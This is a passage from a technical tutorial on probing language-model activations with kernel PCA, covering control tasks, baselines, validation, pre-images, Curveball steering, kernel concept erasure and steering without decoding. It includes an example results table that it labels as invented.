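| Word vectors, no context | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173,000 | 302,000 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96,000 | 515,000 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115,000 | 717,000 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones. This makes sense because a word's random label never changes, whereas its part of speech can ("run" can be a noun or a verb). But the random labels took far more bits to encode, because the probe had to learn them word by word. Voita and Titov repeated the comparison on the same vectors with ten versions of the probe. Accuracy was higher on the random labels in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real labels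 in all ten.

This measure penalises memorisation but not the kernel's computation. The receiver has the activations and can run kernel PCA without labels, so sending the components takes no extra bits. With the XOR points, a linear probe on the original activations would need about one bit per label. After kernel PCA with the kernel (x·y)², almost every label after the first block would need close to zero bits, whether or not the network multiplies the two features. A short description after kernel PCA therefore shows that the label is simple in the kernel's coordinates, but it may not be simple in the network's.

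### Random labels or random activations

Pimentel and colleagues proposed randomising the activations instead of the labels. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argue that the two controls are equivalent. They start from the probe's average loss L, which has three parts:

L = H(Y) − I(h; Y) + E

Here H(Y) is the label's entropy, I(h; Y) is the information the activations carry about the label, and E is the extra loss from an imperfect probe. A low loss can therefore come from informative activations or from a probe that fits well, the two explanations Hewitt and Liang wanted to separate.

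If random labels Y′ are independent of the activations, the information term disappears and the control loss is H(Y′) + E′. Subtracting the real loss gives

L′ − L = I(h; Y) + (E′ − E) + H(Y′) − H(Y)

The last two terms do not depend on the probe. If the analyst keeps the real labels but randomizes the activations, the difference is I(h; Y) + (E″ − E), where E″ is the extra loss in that control. Both controls therefore estimate the same information, and the error depends on whether the probe fits the real and control data equally well.

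The proof assumes perfect randomisation, which Hewitt and Liang's control does not provide. Their labels depend on the word, which a probe can identify from the activations, so the information term is not zero. If it were zero, a multilayer probe could hardly have reached 92.8% accuracy on the control labels.

The experiments give less support than the theory does. Zhu and Rudzicz ranked over 10,000 probe settings by both criteria and found correlations of 0.16 in English, 0.09 in French and 0.14 in Spanish. They describe this as high agreement because accuracy-based and loss-based versions of the same criterion correlated about as weakly, at 0.06 to 0.18. But with correlations this low, the two controls would often lead to different choices of probe, so it makes sense to run both when resources allow.

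### Baselines for the kernel

Control labels show what a probe can memorise, but testing whether kernel PCA needed the trained network requires running the same pipeline on inputs that don't come from that network.

The simplest baseline applies kernel PCA and the linear probe to the raw input, such as pixels, word counts or context-free word vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues roughly halved the error on handwritten digits by replacing ordinary PCA with kernel PCA, without any neural network. If the probe scores as well with kernel PCA on the raw input as with kernel PCA on the activations, its score is not evidence that the network made the property easier to recover.

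Probing an untrained network with the same architecture tests whether the result depends on training. Voita and Titov built such a network from ELMo by randomizing the weights of every layer above the word vectors. They used multilayer probes rather than kernel PCA.

| Property | Word vectors (%) | After a random layer (%) | After the trained layer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 91.3 | 95.7 | 97.8 |
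| Type of phrase | 75.9 | 77.6 | 86.4 |

For part of speech, the random layer alone gave 4.4 of the 6.5 points gained over the word vectors, probably because it mixes in information about neighbouring words. For phrase type, it gave only 1.7 of the 10.5 points. This baseline still used trained word vectors, so measuring their contribution would require a fully random network.

Running kernel PCA on earlier layers shows where the property became recoverable. If the method works equally well several layers earlier, the later layer may only have passed the information on.

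Ordinary PCA with the same number of components shows how much of a gain comes from having fewer weights. The analyst should also compare the methods with the best number of components for each. *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1999) used both methods to remove noise from images of digits. With equal numbers of components, kernel PCA's error was up to eight times smaller. With the best number for each method, it was only 1.6 times smaller for one kind of noise and 1.2 times for the other. Ordinary PCA worked best with 32 components and kernel PCA with 512 or 256, so a comparison using the same number for both could have greatly exaggerated the advantage.

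Each baseline needs its own bandwidth. Distances between word-count vectors and between activations can differ by orders of magnitude, and a bandwidth tuned only for the trained network would put every baseline at a disadvantage.

### A validation protocol

Kernel PCA adds several choices to a probing study, and each can be overfit to the test data. The following protocol therefore uses nested validation, which means choosing the settings on one data split and measuring the result on another.

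1. Divide the data into five parts by source, so that no template, document or author appears in more than one part.
2. Set one part aside for testing. Divide the other four again, also by source, into training and validation data.
3. For each kernel and bandwidth, compute the row means and components from the training data only. Fit linear probes with different numbers of components and penalties, and score them on the validation data.
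4. Choose the settings with the best average validation score, refit everything on all four parts and test once on the part set aside.
5. Repeat with each of the other parts as the test set, and give every baseline the same search.

With 12 combinations of kernel and bandwidth, four inner splits and five outer splits, the search takes 240 kernel decompositions and the final fits take five more. Trying different values of d adds little computation because one decomposition provides all the components.

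Splitting by source matters because activations from the same template or document can be near neighbours, and an RBF kernel relies on near neighbours. In the data Raval and colleagues used for steering, each prompt for traits such as humour appears twice, once with a neutral answer and once with an answer that shows the trait. If these data were used for probing, a random split would often put the same prompt in both the training and test sets. Keeping the two versions together would fix that, but questions on the same narrow subject could still fall on both sides of the split, so splitting by topic is stricter.

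The study should report held-out accuracy for every value of d it tried, for real and control labels and for each baseline. An accuracy curve that rises within ten components means something different from one that rises only after a thousand, even if both reach 85%. The main result should still use the d chosen on validation data, since choosing the d with the highest test accuracy would overstate performance.

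### An invented set of results

The numbers below are invented. They show held-out accuracy for four yes-or-no properties of sentences, where guessing would give 50%. Differences of one or two points are within sampling error.

| Method (invented accuracies, %) | Irony | Tense | Topic | Politeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all activations | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Ordinary PCA, 100 components | 69 | 84 | 69 | 69 |
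| Kernel PCA, 100 components | 85 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Kernel PCA on word counts | 58 | 57 | 84 | 60 |
| Kernel PCA on an untrained network | 59 | 58 | 83 | 61 |
| Kernel PCA on an earlier layer | 66 | 65 | 84 | 67 |
| Kernel PCA, templates absent from training | 83 | 83 | 82 | 55 |

A researcher who compared only the first and third rows would find the same 15-point gain for all four properties and might conclude that the network represents each of them nonlinearly.

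For tense, ordinary PCA does as well as kernel PCA, so there is no sign that curved boundaries helped. The original linear probe probably had too many weights for its training set, and more data or a stronger penalty should bring it close to 84%.

Kernel PCA recovers topic almost as well from word counts, from an untrained network and from an earlier layer. The network may well represent topic, but the gain from kernel PCA is not evidence that it does, because the kernel can recover topic without anything the network learned.

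The politeness probe fails on new templates, so it probably learned which templates tended to be polite. A better training set would contain polite and impolite versions of each template.

Irony is the most convincing case because the gain requires both the kernel and the trained network, and it carries over to new templates. But the kernel might have combined two simpler properties that a linear probe can detect separately, such as positive wording and an unpleasant situation. Testing whether the network itself combines them requires an intervention.

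### The pre-image problem

With a linear probe, the analyst can shift an activation along the probe's weight vector and run the network's remaining layers on the result. The analyst can make the same kind of shift in kernel PCA coordinates, but those layers take activation vectors as input, so the analyst must first find a pre-image, which is an activation vector that maps to the shifted coordinates.

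Mika and colleagues point out that an exact pre-image may not exist. For the RBF kernel, every activation x has a position Φ(x) of length one in feature space, because k(x, x) = 1. The squared length of the midpoint between two such positions is

‖½Φ(x) + ½Φ(y)‖² = (1 + k(x, y))/2

which is less than one unless x and y are the same. No activation has that position. Even moving halfway from one real activation to another leads to a point that the network could never produce.

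A pre-image also may not be unique. In the XOR example with the kernel (x·y)², suppose an analyst wants to change the kernel coordinate √2x₁x₂ of the point (1, 1) from √2 to −√2. Moving the point to (1, −1) or (−1, 1) would work, as would moving it to any other point where x₁x₂ = −1. These edits could have opposite effects on the network.

Mika and colleagues look for the activation z whose position is closest to the target. For the RBF kernel, they start from a guess and repeatedly replace it with

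z_new = Σ γᵢk(z, hᵢ)hᵢ / Σ γᵢk(z, hᵢ)

where γᵢ is the weight of training activation hᵢ in the target point. The result is always a weighted combination of training activations, with more influence from those near z. If the denominator gets close to zero, the calculation becomes unstable and has to restart from another guess.

This method tends to make unusual inputs more typical. When Mika and colleagues reconstructed a handwritten 3, ordinary PCA gave something close to the original, while kernel PCA gave a more standard 3. That helps remove noise, but in an intervention it would also erase details the analyst meant to leave alone, and losing them might change the network's behaviour.

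An analyst could instead follow the gradient of the probe's score, which avoids inversion. In the XOR example, the score is proportional to x₁x₂ and its gradient to (x₂, x₁). Starting at (1, 1), lowering the score in small steps moves the point towards (0, 0). The gradient vanishes there, so the edit stops before the label changes. Starting at (1.01, 1), the same procedure eventually makes x₂ negative, while starting at (1, 1.01) makes x₁ negative, so a tiny difference in the starting point determines which feature the edit reverses.

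Replacing the activation with a real one that has the desired label ensures the network can process it, but the inputs that produced the two activations will usually differ in other ways too. Modell's Manifold Probe avoids the problem because it fits its curve directly in activation space.

### Curveball steering

Raval and colleagues' method, Curveball steering, is an intervention on language models that uses kernel PCA directly. They collect activations from examples that do and don't show a behaviour, such as seeking power, and compute 20 components with a polynomial kernel. The steering direction s is the difference between the two class means in these coordinates, scaled to length one. For each new token, the method computes the activation's coordinates z(h), moves them a distance α along s and uses an approximate inverse ψ to return to activation space. It then adds back the part of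 the original activation that the inverse could not reproduce:

h_new = ψ(z(h) + αs) + [h − ψ(z(h))]

The term in brackets is the residual. With α = 0 the activation stays the same, so the method avoids the loss of detail in Mika and colleagues' reconstructions. The edit is the difference between two reconstructions, and its size and direction can vary with h, whereas ordinary linear steering adds the same vector to every activation.

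Raval and colleagues chose the kernel settings that best reconstructed activations on a held-out 25% of the data. This is a sensible safeguard, because settings chosen for their effect on the model's output could contribute to that effect. Sutter and colleagues' theorem shows the extreme case, in which the map is completely flexible.

They compared the method with linear steering on two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Phi-3.5-mini. The first four rows give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour. The other rows give the increase in a trait score out of 100, which another language model assigned.

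| Behaviour or trait | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking power | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Seeking wealth | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Accepting correction | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
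| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball steering did better than linear steering in seven of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice behaviours. On writing style, it did better in only three of eight, while linear steering did better in four and one was a tie. The paper calls the improvement consistent, but that fits only the multiple-choice results. Those results are also the highest values over a range of steering strengths, which favours the method whose results vary more.

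In a separate test on artificial data, Raval and colleagues varied the curvature of the surface on which the points lay. Linear steering and Curveball steering performed similarly on nearly flat surfaces. On strongly curved ones, linear steering pushed points off the surface, while Curveball steering kept them about three times closer to it.

These results show that edits based on kernel PCA can change a model's behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that the model represents the behaviour nonlinearly. The linear method used one difference between class means in the full activation space, so the two methods differ in the kernel, the number of dimensions, and how the edit adapts to each activation. Steering with 20 ordinary principal components and the same residual step would isolate the kernel's contribution, and random shifts of the same size would show how much any disturbance changes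 the answers. Raval and colleagues tested only models with up to 4 billion weights, and their method has to compare every generated token with the stored training activations.

### Erasing a concept under one kernel

The opposite intervention removes a property from the representation. If the network uses that property, its behaviour should change. This test works only if the property is really gone, which is hard to ensure with kernels.

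Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, tried to remove gender from GloVe word vectors, which represent words without context. Each word was labeled male-biased or female-biased. They approximated a kernel's feature space with 1,024 Nyström features and searched there for the direction whose removal most hurt a linear classifier, which adapted to each attempt. They then trained a small network to make the corresponding change to the original vectors, producing approximate pre-images.

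Before the erasure, every kernel they tried predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The table shows the accuracy afterwards.

| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel, same settings (%) | Another polynomial kernel (%) | Another RBF kernel (%) | Multilayer probe (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

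Ravfogel and colleagues asked whether some kernel's feature space contains all the information about gender, so that erasing it there would remove it completely. They found no such kernel. Erasure worked fairly well against classifiers that used the same kernel and hardly at all against those that used others. Even changing the settings of a polynomial kernel raised the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 59% to 98%. Combining several kernels did not solve the problem either.

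Erasing everything would also remove gender, so it matters that the rest of the vectors' content survived well. Their agreement with human judgements of word similarity hardly changed. In a separate test on biographies, a linear classifier predicted a person's profession from BERT's activations with 76.9% accuracy before RBF erasure and 74.2% after it.

After erasing a property found by kernel PCA, the analyst should train new probes of several kinds. If any of them can still recover the property, later layers might recover it too, so unchanged behaviour is not evidence that the network ignores it. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) calls nonlinear erasure a largely open problem and warns that it can also damage unrelated information.

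### Steering without decoding

Steering can also succeed when probing fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) tested six language models on 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, Nadaf subtracted the average activation on prompts without worked examples from the average on prompts with them. Adding this difference, called a function vector, to the activation for a new prompt often made the model perform the task.

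Nadaf then tried to read the correct answer from activations without the added vector, first with the logit lens, which applies the model's own output step to the activations of an earlier layer. Nadaf counted a task as decodable if the right token was among the ten highest-scoring ones more than 10% of the time at some layer, and as steerable if the vector produced the right answer more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 10 were steerable but not decodable, and only 3 were the reverse. On the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, steering gave the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens reached at most 5.6%.

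A multilayer probe recovered the answer in 5 of those 10 cases. Nadaf split the data so that no input appeared in both the training and test sets, and trained a second probe on shuffled labels as a control. In an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, the logit lens found a word's first letter 8.1% of the time, the multilayer probe 91.2% and the control 34.6%. The first letter was encoded, but not in a form that the model's output step could decode.

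The control also showed that the multilayer probe's high accuracy on object colour was not evidence of decoding. The probe had the right colour among its top ten answers 82–88% of the time in all six models, but the control scored 88–99%. There are so few common colours that a probe can list most of them without using the activations.

In the other five cases, steering worked 46–90% of the time, but neither the logit lens nor the multilayer probe found the answer. This doesn't prove the answer was absent. The data sets had fewer than 100 inputs each, and a larger probe might have succeeded. For synonyms, the right answer for a test word may never have appeared among the training labels, which would make the answer much harder to predict.

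Another, simpler reason for some of the gap is that the probes examined the model without the vector, whereas the steering score came from the model with it. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so a low score there means the unsteered model was not about to give the right answer. Nadaf interprets the vectors as task instructions rather than answers, in which case later layers could compute the answer.

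After steering, the logit lens score in Nadaf's experiments rose from 1.2% to 91.8% for object colours in the instruction-tuned Mistral model. For first letters in the base Llama model, it stayed below 4%, even though steering still worked. An analyst could test whether the steering vector acts as an instruction by training probes on activations from the steered runs to identify the task instead of the answer.
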